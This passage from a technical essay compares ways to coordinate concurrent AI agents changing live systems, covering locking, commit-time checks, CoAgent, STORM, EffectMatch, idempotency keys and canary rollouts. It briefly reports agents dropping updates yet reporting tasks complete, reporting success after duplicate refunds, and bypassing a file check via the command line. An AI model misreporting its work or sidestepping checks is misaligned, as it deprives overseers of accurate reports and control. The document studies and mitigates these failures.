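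Two agents can also block each other. *CoAgent* repeated the canary test with locks. A could not change geo because B had locked it for reading, and B could not create the canary because A had locked the whole list of programs. The system resolved this deadlock by cancelling B, letting A finish and running B again. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the agents took when run one after the other.

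Agents tend to misuse locks they manage themselves. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, found that its agents held locks too long, failed to release them or edited a shared file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor wrote elsewhere that more prompting did not help. It is safer for the tool to take and release the lock, and for the lock to have a time limit. The service must then refuse writes from an agent whose lock has expired, or a slow agent could overwrite newer work, as the DynamoDB worker did.

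In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes a variant that the database company Chroma uses for agents writing a shared wiki. An agent locks each page when it first reads it. If an older job needs a page that a newer job has locked, the newer job gives up its locks and tries again later, which prevents deadlocks. The edits it has already made stay in place, and on the next attempt the agent works out what is left to do. Keeping the edits saves a lot of work and is acceptable for a wiki, which is still useful when partly updated, but it would not suit bookkeeping, where a partly posted set of entries would be wrong.

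### Refusing and starting again

The system can also let agents work without locks and record what each one reads. When an agent is ready to commit, the system checks whether anything that agent read has changed. If so, it refuses the commit and the agent starts again. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control. Agents don't have to wait for each other, so it works well when conflicts are rare and repeating the work takes little time or compute.

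Long tasks suffer twice, because they are more likely to meet a conflict and lose more work when they do. Suppose that conflicts arrive at a steady rate r and that a task takes time t. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−rt), so the agent needs e^(rt) attempts on average, and the expected total time is

t × e^(rt)

With one conflict an hour, a six-minute task takes 6.6 minutes on average, but a two-hour task takes nearly 15 hours. If the agent can split the two-hour task into twenty independent parts and commit each one separately, the total falls to about 2.2 hours. These figures assume that the system detects conflicts only at the end of an attempt, and earlier detection would save some of that time.

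Reading widely also makes restarts more frequent. In the canary test, B first read the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

Starting again is harder on a live system. A database can keep a transaction's changes private until the commit, and discard them if it rejects the commit. An agent repairing a cluster often has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next, so its changes are already live when it has to start again. A person or program then has to undo them.

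### Working on separate copies

Coding agents often work on separate copies of the same files. Each agent finishes its task without seeing the others' edits, and a program or a person then merges the results. The agents don't have to wait for each other and can't disturb each other's work before the merge.

Merging software mostly checks for overlapping edits, so it can miss other conflicts. Even if someone could copy a live cluster, a merge would not have caught the canary fault, because A had changed three existing programs and B had added a new one. The merged result therefore needs its own test.

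Agents may also respond to a merge conflict by dropping the work. An early version of Chroma's wiki used Git for merging. In seven of the eight cases Escriva describes, the agent gave up an update after a conflict or an outdated reading. In the eighth, the update was no longer necessary. An operator should count skipped updates as unfinished work, because an agent may otherwise report that the task is complete.

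Merging is safest for data where every contribution can be added. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) had four agents add steps to a shared plan in Letta, a system that gives agents a common memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared because later writes replaced earlier ones. A service that appended each step to the current list would have kept them all. But no rule like this can settle a disagreement, such as two agents choosing different databases for the same product.

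### Repairing only what the change affected

CoAgent's designers argue that agents can do something ordinary database programs cannot, which is to judge whether a change matters and repair the part of their work that depended on it. Their program sits between the agents and the live system and works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The final result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in that order.
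2. The agents work at the same time, and most of their changes take effect immediately. Each tool declares what it reads and what it changes. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes of agents before it in the order and hides those of agents after it.
3. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs the steps that relied on the old value.
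4. If changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the ones that came too soon so that they can take effect in their proper place.

The fixed order stops agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose the research and marketing budgets are both $800. One agent must set research to half of marketing, and another must set marketing to half of research. If they act at the same time, both budgets become $400. If each agent is then notified of the other's change and corrects its own figure, both budgets fall to $200, then $100, and so on. If the research agent goes first, research becomes $400, marketing becomes $200, and the agents stop.

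The undo step matters when one change builds on another. Suppose a program runs in 3 copies, the first agent in the order adds 2, and the second doubles the number. The right result is 10. If the doubling happens first, there are 6 copies, and adding 2 gives 8. CoAgent instead undoes the doubling and adds 2 to the original 3. The doubling then runs again on 5, which gives 10.

In the canary test, A's repair of geo triggered a message to B. B reread geo's image, saw that only the canary's image depended on it, and corrected that image with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change and kept the rest of its work.

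The researchers compared the methods on ten workloads, including the canary test. Five were simulated office tasks and five were Kubernetes repairs, with ten trials of each. The last column shows average speed relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Time in the canary test | Canary's image | Speed across ten workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Right | 1.0 |
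| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | About 1.5 times |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Right | 1.04 times |
| Restarting | 63.7 s | Right | 0.93 times |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Right | 1.4 times |

Without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Restarting led to 0.95 aborted attempts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running them in turn, and its correctness was within 5 per cent of that baseline. The researchers paired the tasks so that they would conflict, so the 13 per cent does not measure how often uncoordinated agents succeed in everyday work.

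### Where repair can fail

CoAgent's guarantee holds only if each notified agent judges the change correctly. In 5 of the 100 trials, the agent received the message but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model. A stronger one may do better, since models differed widely in Santos-Grueiro's tests of such notices. At a 5 per cent error rate, a job with 20 such judgements has a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistake, if the errors are independent.

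The method also depends on undoing changes. Before a CoAgent tool acts, it saves whatever it will need to restore the earlier state, such as a full copy of a database it is about to delete. Each tool comes with a script that does the restoring. Emails and payments have no such script, so CoAgent holds them back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Restoring the data may not undo every consequence. If CoAgent restored the 37 deleted accounts a few minutes later, some customers would already have tried to sign in and failed.

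CoAgent, like Concord, detects only changes made through its own tools, which is a more serious limit for most companies. A company would have to feed it other changes, such as customers' sign-ins, from the database's log, or check for them separately at commit.

### The case for mechanical checks

A program can refuse any write based on outdated data, regardless of how the model assesses the change. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in STORM, a system for coding agents that share a folder. STORM records which version of each file an agent has read. It accepts a write only if none of those files has changed since the agent read it, including files the agent is not editing.

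When STORM rejects a write, it returns the file's current text, the changes since the agent last read it and a list of other outdated files. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits. The agent keeps its earlier reasoning and revises one edit instead of restarting the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such details help an agent adapt better than a bare instruction to retry, provided the model is capable enough to use them.

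Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used STORM to fill in missing code in 16 Python projects. On average, they passed 82.5 per cent of each project's tests, compared with 63.8 per cent for agents on separate copies and 66.4 per cent for a single agent. The refusals explain only part of this lead, because the score fell to 70.9 per cent without the comments that STORM's agents left to state the purpose of each edit. With the models from Qwen and DeepSeek, a single agent scored higher than STORM on this measure, but STORM passed more tests in total because it did better on some large projects.

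How well separate copies work may depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which agents on separate copies scored 63.3 per cent, ahead of both a single agent (57.2 per cent) and agents sharing a copy without isolation (55.5 per cent). STORM's advantage over separate copies was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on one another.

STORM has limitations too. It rejects an edit if someone has changed an unrelated function in the same file. It also controls only its own editing tool, so an agent can bypass the check by changing a file from the command line, and STORM can detect that change only afterwards.

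*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies a similar check to agents that read and write shared text through web requests. The server logs every item an agent fetches, so the agent does not have to declare what it has read. In 80 trials, four agents designed a data pipeline together, each writing one part and reading all four. With the check on, none of 638 commits was based on an outdated version of another part, compared with 590 of 639 with it off. The check caused about 15 refusals per trial, nearly one for every successful commit.

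The server's log is incomplete because agents often rely on what they remember from earlier in the conversation. Only 26.1 per cent of the agents' uses of shared items came with a request in the same step. The log also keeps earlier requests, which helps considerably, but Khan still finds that it covers less than 70 per cent of genuine reads in the main workload.

A system that rejects writes also needs a limit on retries. If each attempt fails with probability c, the chance of success within K attempts is 1 − c^K. With 16 agents writing to the same items, 85.6 per cent of attempts failed. At that rate, an agent has a 54 per cent chance of success within five attempts and needs 20 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Conflicts that come in bursts would require more attempts.

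More retries do not make the agents agree. When several agents wrote to one shared text, the result contradicted itself in every trial with the check on and in 85.6 per cent of trials with it off. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including incompatible ones, whereas later writes erased some contributions when it was off. For shared text, the agents should take turns or one agent should write the final version.

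### What locking and restarting cost

Khan, who studied concurrency anomalies, recommends locking when wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to collaborate. A lock can stop an agent before it calls the model, whereas a check at commit happens after the call. But in the program Khan tested, the model ran even when the agent failed to get a lock, so the experiment did not show this saving.

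Checking at commit had less measured overhead overall than locking. The check raised token use by about 8 per cent in one workflow and had no clear effect in the others. In a separate test with more frequent conflicts, each refusal led to about one extra model call. Locking added little overhead in two workflows, but in a third, where three agents handled a support ticket in turn, it added 62 per cent with GPT-4o and 124 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

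Locking, though, prevented every outdated result, while the check missed 3 per cent in the ticket workflow. An agent there had read an old version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything, so the check never ran. Neither method guaranteed useful work. In a workflow with an editor and a reviewer, both avoided outdated results by discarding the reviewer's contribution every time.

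This modest overhead seems to contradict the results in *CoAgent*, where both methods lost nearly all the benefit of running agents together. The difference probably comes from how much work each conflict delayed or discarded. Khan's agents usually lost one model call, while the agents in the CoAgent tests held locks for a whole task or restarted it. A company can therefore greatly reduce the overhead of mechanical control by having its agents commit in small steps.

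Mechanical checks also refuse some work unnecessarily. Khan tested whether agents' decisions changed when they were given the current value instead of the outdated or missing one. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the editor's in none of 100. An engineer resolving tickets changed its decision in 18 of 33. Letting agents judge whether a change matters could save the editor's work, but letting the reviewer proceed would be a mistake. A system can combine the two approaches by notifying agents of changes while they work, so that they can repair their plans early, and still checking the premises mechanically at commit.

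### Choosing a method

How to handle conflicting changes depends mainly on how long the task takes, how often others change the information it relies on, and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Short task, rare conflicts | Refuse outdated writes and retry |
| Short final step, frequent conflicts | Have the tool lock the records once the model has decided, then check and write |
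| Long task made of independent parts | Commit each part separately and redo only the refused ones |
| Long task with connected parts, reversible changes | Notify the agent, let it repair its plan, and check again at commit |
| Files or documents that are easy to copy | Work on separate copies and test the merged result |
| Payment, email or permanent deletion | Wait for related tasks to finish, then check and commit in one step where the service allows it |

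If fewer than one attempt in ten runs into a conflict, restarting adds at most about 11 per cent to the work, and a more elaborate method is hard to justify. Many companies may have conflict rates this low. Khan found no outdated results of this kind in 600 public records of agents at work, but few of those agents shared data that others could change. A company whose agents share such data should measure its own rate.

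An agent should return to the human approver when its repair goes beyond what the approval allows. If a person had approved B's canary with one specific image, replacing that image would need a new approval, even though the replacement corrects a fault. If the person had instead approved a canary with "the same image as geo", the approval would already cover the repair.

The agent should also ask when it reaches its retry limit, or when two agents have incompatible instructions. For example, one agent may raise a program's memory while another lowers it to save money, and retrying won't determine which goal matters more. The new request should show what has changed since the first approval so that the approver doesn't have to reread the whole list.

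Asking for approval again starts another wait, and the list of dormant accounts changes so often that a manager who had to approve every version might never finish. It is better to agree in advance which changes the agent may handle alone, such as removing accounts from the list when their owners have signed in, and to ask again only about the others.

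## Checking what the commit actually did

An agent can have a current approval, pass an atomic check and receive a success message, and still have done something nobody approved. The check covers the facts behind the decision and the message confirms that the database ran the command, but neither covers everything the command caused.

Triggers are one reason to check what a commit actually did. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* describes a trigger as a function that the database runs automatically whenever a certain type of operation takes place. Suppose a forgotten trigger copies the address of every deleted customer to a mailing list for win-back offers. The account deletion then succeeds, but it also adds 41,163 people to a list that the manager has never heard of.

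Marti, who proposed a correction to PostgreSQL's manual, pointed out that a command may also match rows without changing them because a trigger suppressed the change. For example, if a trigger protects accounts involved in a legal dispute, the agent may report that the deletion is complete when some of the accounts are still there.

If the connection drops after a service carries out an action but before the success message arrives, the agent gets an error even though the action worked.

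### Inspecting changes in a held transaction

In a held transaction, the database has carried out a set of changes but has not yet made them permanent. The program that opened the transaction can read the new state, while other users normally still see the old one. The program can inspect the real result before anyone relies on it, and can still undo everything.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a program called EffectMatch on this idea. In their example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and a trigger that nobody mentioned adds a notification whenever that happens. EffectMatch handles the action in six stages:

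1. The application states the approved changes. Invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else changes. The approval is valid for one run in the current state, so it lapses if somebody blocklists the vendor in the meantime.
2. EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could have a lasting effect, such as triggers or network access. It must be able to either observe or block each one, and otherwise it refuses to start.
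3. The command runs in a held transaction. The database reports success, and the trigger adds its notification.
4. EffectMatch collects a record of every change, including those made by triggers. It first forces any delayed triggers to run, so that they can't act after the inspection.
5. It compares the two lists. The approved list has one change and the recorded list has two, so EffectMatch undoes both changes and the invoice stays pending.
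6. It saves the decision. Programs that were due to act on the paid invoice have to read this decision first, and they stop.

The approved list must come from a source other than the agent. If the agent derived the list from its own command, the list would include any mistakes in that command, and the comparison would miss them. In the account example, the company's software could build the list at the start of the transaction from the manager's approval and the current sign-in times. The list would contain 41,163 accounts and their orders, so the comparison would show the additions to the mailing list as unapproved changes.

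EffectMatch would detect them only if it were monitoring the mailing list's table. Zhang and colleagues choose in advance which tables to monitor, including some that the action should not change. A comparison that only counts changes per table would also miss a single differing name between two imports of 200 customers.

### Exact, diverged or indeterminate

Let A be the approved changes and E the changes that EffectMatch recorded. Both are lists in which repeats count, so two notifications are not the same as one. EffectMatch reaches one of three verdicts:

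| Verdict | Condition | Meaning for invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete, and E = A | Only the invoice changed, as approved |
| Diverged | E is complete, and E ≠ A | The invoice changed, and so did something else |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch cannot establish that E is complete | The invoice changed, but there may be other changes that it could not observe |

Dependent work continues only after an exact result. The third verdict keeps a lack of evidence from passing as success.

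How much a verdict can achieve depends on the system that carries out the action. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three classes:

| Class | What EffectMatch controls | After a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Promotable, such as a database transaction or a draft that needs publishing | It inspects the result before it becomes permanent | It discards the result |
| Mediated, such as a payment service that the agent can reach only through EffectMatch | It builds each request from the approval, then reads the result afterwards | It blocks dependent work, but the effect remains |
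| Opaque, meaning an outside service without those controls | It restricts the requests that pass through it, then examines whatever evidence it can get | It blocks dependent work, but the effect remains |

### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues wrote out the approved result for 12 public shopping, customer-support and travel tasks before running them. They introduced faults by leaving out a write, repeating one, altering a value or changing an unrelated field. Across three repetitions of each case, these faults produced a total of 117 wrong results, and EffectMatch rejected all of them. A simpler method, which undoes the work whenever a tool returns an error, accepted all 117 because no tool returned an error.

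In another 27 runs, the repeated write made no difference to the final result. EffectMatch accepted all of them, while the simpler method needlessly rejected 12.

A larger test covered 206 tasks, again with three runs of each version:

| Version of the task | No check | Undo on a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct results out of 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| One write left out: wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
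| One write repeated: wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The simpler method lost 21 correct results because the agent had met an error along the way and recovered from it.

EffectMatch's perfect scores in the larger test are weaker evidence than they look. The approved results were saved from an earlier fault-free run, and the researchers replayed the same tool calls each time, so a match was nearly guaranteed. The test shows that the comparison works and that tool errors are a poor substitute for it, but not that a company can state the right result in advance, which is harder. The 12 hand-written tasks are better evidence of this, but the researchers chose tasks whose requests left no open questions. They supported only three of the 21 database tasks they considered.

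Another experiment shows why inspection after execution is necessary. It used 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing the cases without running anything, approved 8 pairs and held back 30, so it let 8 hidden effects through and stopped 30 harmless actions. A better reviewer could only have made fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other. Comparing the results after execution distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs.

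The comparison adds little computing time. Across 18 of the simulated tasks, the median increase was 1.08 milliseconds. On PostgreSQL, checking the possible routes added about 15 milliseconds to an operation with five changes. Comparing 500 changes took 2.92 milliseconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes. If that proportion held, comparing the roughly 164,700 deletions in the account example would take about a second.

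Locking is a larger drawback. EffectMatch locks every table it watches from before the first read until the commit, and for some comparisons it reads the tables in full both before and after the action. With 5,000,000 accounts, customers could wait a long time to sign in. A company with tables that large would do better to record only the changed rows and work in small batches. A program should make the comparison, because if a manager took ten minutes to do it, the tables would stay locked the whole time.

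A crash can also leave a gap. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped EffectMatch after it saved the result but before it saved its decision. Every result was correct, but dependent work stayed blocked until somebody could reconcile the records, which is the safer way to fail when the work involves a payment.

### When the reply is lost

A held transaction does not help with a refund through a payment company, where the main danger is a lost reply. Without the reply, the agent may refund the customer twice if it assumes the refund failed and sends it again, or not at all if it assumes the refund succeeded.

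The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service records the key and doesn't carry out the same request twice. *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe, describes how version 1 of its API saves the first response and returns it to any later request with the same key. If the amount or another detail has changed, the API returns an error instead.

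Stripe may remove an idempotency key once it is 24 hours old, so an agent that resumes after a long pause should look up the refund before retrying. Stripe also saves server errors, so a retry with the same key returns the same error. An agent that uses a new key to get past the error loses its protection against issuing the refund twice.

A repeated success message can also be out of date. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, the service returns the original response even if the underlying state has since changed. If a colleague reversed the refund before the retry, the retry still returns the original success message.

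Where a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the agent can check whether an action took effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in August with a small Gemini model and simulated tools. One task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The comparison agent retried after every error without checking. The other agent's tools first checked for the intended result, retried only if it was missing, and used idempotency keys.

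| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, retrying blindly | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 25 runs. Mansoor and colleagues' own figures show a significant reduction at the usual 5 per cent level in only four of the six settings, though they call it significant in all six. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking.

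A separate test on the customer task used checks without retries. It succeeded in about 80 per cent of runs and made duplicates in 20 per cent. The corresponding figures were 72 and 28 per cent for checking and then retrying, and 58 and 42 per cent for blind retries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check, and a retry adds another chance of error.

An agent that checks before retrying can still duplicate an action, because a request can time out while the service is still working on it. For example, the agent may find no refund and send another, and then the first one goes through. Li (2026) measured this problem with nine recent models in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs when it had finished and only the reply was lost, but in 56 per cent when the request was still in progress.

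Waiting longer helps only if the service has a known time limit. When requests finished 90 seconds after the agent sent them, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got the right result in only 84 per cent. Li also proves that no method based on checking alone can be reliable without a known time limit.

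Offering a key for every write worked better. Duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent, and those that remained came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. Automatic retries in the software beneath the agent cut the share of fully correct runs from 72 to 50 per cent, because they repeated actions before the model received any error. Operators should turn off these retries for writes without a key. An AWS sample program, for example, disables retries and runs a payment step at most once.

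Models may not manage their own keys reliably. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write small programs containing several actions. If a program fails halfway, some actions have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, keys chosen by the model did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new key. Li's agents did better, probably because they were repeating a single request and most were stronger models.

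It is safer for the surrounding program to assign the key, for example by combining the approval number with the number of the refund. A key computed from the request's contents is less reliable. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that such a key would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched legitimate repeats in 30 cases.

Their main study used naturally occurring failures rather than planted ones. They estimate that when a program failed partway, the agent's recovery did harm in about a quarter of cases (plausible range 16 to 34 per cent). Nearly all the cases came from a simulated shop, and many of the models were old. A third of the harmful recoveries involved no duplicate. For example, the agent emptied a shopping cart or ordered the wrong product, and an idempotency key can't prevent a wrong first order.

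The refunds need to be counted even when the agent reports success. In 90 per cent of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Starting small and stopping early

Some harm becomes visible only after the commit, when customers start to complain. An agent can limit it by acting on a small part of production first, as engineers do with a canary release of new software. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20 per cent of requests. If only 5 per cent of traffic goes to that version, 1 per cent of all requests fail, and engineers can withdraw it before it does more damage. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

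Withdrawing software stops the harm but does not restore deleted accounts. The agent could therefore disable the accounts first, which is easy to reverse, and delete them some days later.

The agent could disable 100 accounts, then 1,000, then 10,000, then the remaining 30,063. It should pick the first 100 at random, because the lowest account numbers belong to the oldest customers, whose records may be unusual. Even a random batch of 100 will miss rare problems, so the later batches need limits too.

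Between batches, the company has to wait long enough for problems to appear. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists making releases in quick succession without such a pause as a common mistake. Graphite, which sells tools for software teams, quotes Amazon as waiting at least one hour after the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. Amazon also waits for a minimum amount of activity, such as 100 requests of the relevant type. In the account example, the agent should wait until the nightly job has processed the first batch.

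These pauses lengthen the check-then-commit gap, so the agent has to recheck the sign-in times for every batch. The approval must also stay valid for the whole rollout, because one that expires at 18:00 on the first day would stop the work after the first batch or two.

Google notes that performance problems usually appear only under heavy load. A small first batch is therefore most informative at a busy hour, but the large remainder is safer to run when traffic is low. Google also advises running one canary at a time, because when several overlap it is hard to tell which change caused a problem. If the company keeps its customer data in several databases, the agent should finish one before starting the next. AWS similarly avoids releasing changes to several of a region's Availability Zones (separate groups of data centres) at the same time.

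Each batch then needs limits that a program enforces. With transactions of up to 1,000 accounts, suitable values might be:

| Limit | Setting | Problem that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rows changed | Undo the transaction if it affects more than 1,000 accounts | A lost condition makes every account match |
| Other tables | Undo it if any unexpected table has changed | A forgotten trigger |
| Lock timeout | Give up after waiting 2 seconds for a locked row | Another job is using the same accounts |
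| Transaction time | Cancel after 10 seconds | Customers have to wait for locked rows |
| Skipped accounts | Stop the rollout if a batch skips more than 50 | Something has changed many sign-in times |
| Customer errors | Stop it if failed sign-ins exceed the normal range for that hour | Harm that the database does not show |

The program has to test the first two limits before the commit, while it can still undo the changes. Such a cap would also have limited the damage from Cloudflare's clean-up program.

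A lock timeout limits how long the agent's command waits for locks held by other users. To limit how long other users wait for the agent, the company needs a timeout on the whole transaction, which PostgreSQL has offered since version 17. The lock timeout matters most when an agent changes a table's structure. Many such changes need a lock on the whole table, and other queries can queue behind the command while it waits for that lock. Giving up after two seconds and retrying later keeps the queue short.

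The limit on skipped accounts has to allow for elapsed time. At the sign-in rate in the example, a batch of 1,000 would skip about one account at 13:40 and about 13 two days later. Fifty skipped accounts would suggest another cause, such as an import that has overwritten the sign-in times. The agent should then stop and leave the decision to a person rather than raise the limit, which would defeat its purpose.

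### Records for finding the cause

If something goes wrong despite these precautions, the company has to find out why, because drift and a stale approval need different remedies. Besides the approval itself, it should keep:

- the staging run, with its exact command, settings, data and result
- the preview, with the facts it contained and the time of reading
- the command that ran in production, the address of the system and the idempotency key
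- the facts behind the approval, as the database held them at the commit
- every change the command made, including those made by triggers
- all replies, timeouts and retries.

With these records, an investigator can usually separate the causes:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No test, preview or approval matches the command and the system it ran on | Nobody checked the action, as at PocketOS |
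| A fact behind the approval changed before the commit | The approval went stale |
| Those facts were unchanged, but the command had other effects than in staging | Staging differed from production |
| The effects were the same as in staging, and still harmful | The test or the approval overlooked something |
| The same change appears twice under one approval | The agent retried after a lost reply |

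A failure can have more than one cause, and a changed fact may not have contributed to the harm. If the database host can create branches from past states, the investigator can turn off outgoing messages and rerun the command on two branches of production, one from 10:00 and one from 13:40. If the command does harm only on the later branch, that suggests a change during the wait was responsible. If it works on both, the cause is probably something the branches leave out.

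When an action fails, it helps to take an extra snapshot right afterward. Trofimov and Novikov compared the database before the failed program, just after it and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two snapshots shows what the failed program had already changed, and comparing the last two shows what the agent did while trying to recover.

The company should store these records outside the transaction they describe, or undoing the transaction will erase them too. It should also test that the recording works. Trofimov and Novikov's program at first skipped large tables, so it reported no change when shopping carts had changed. They found the fault by checking whether the program detected changes they knew had happened.
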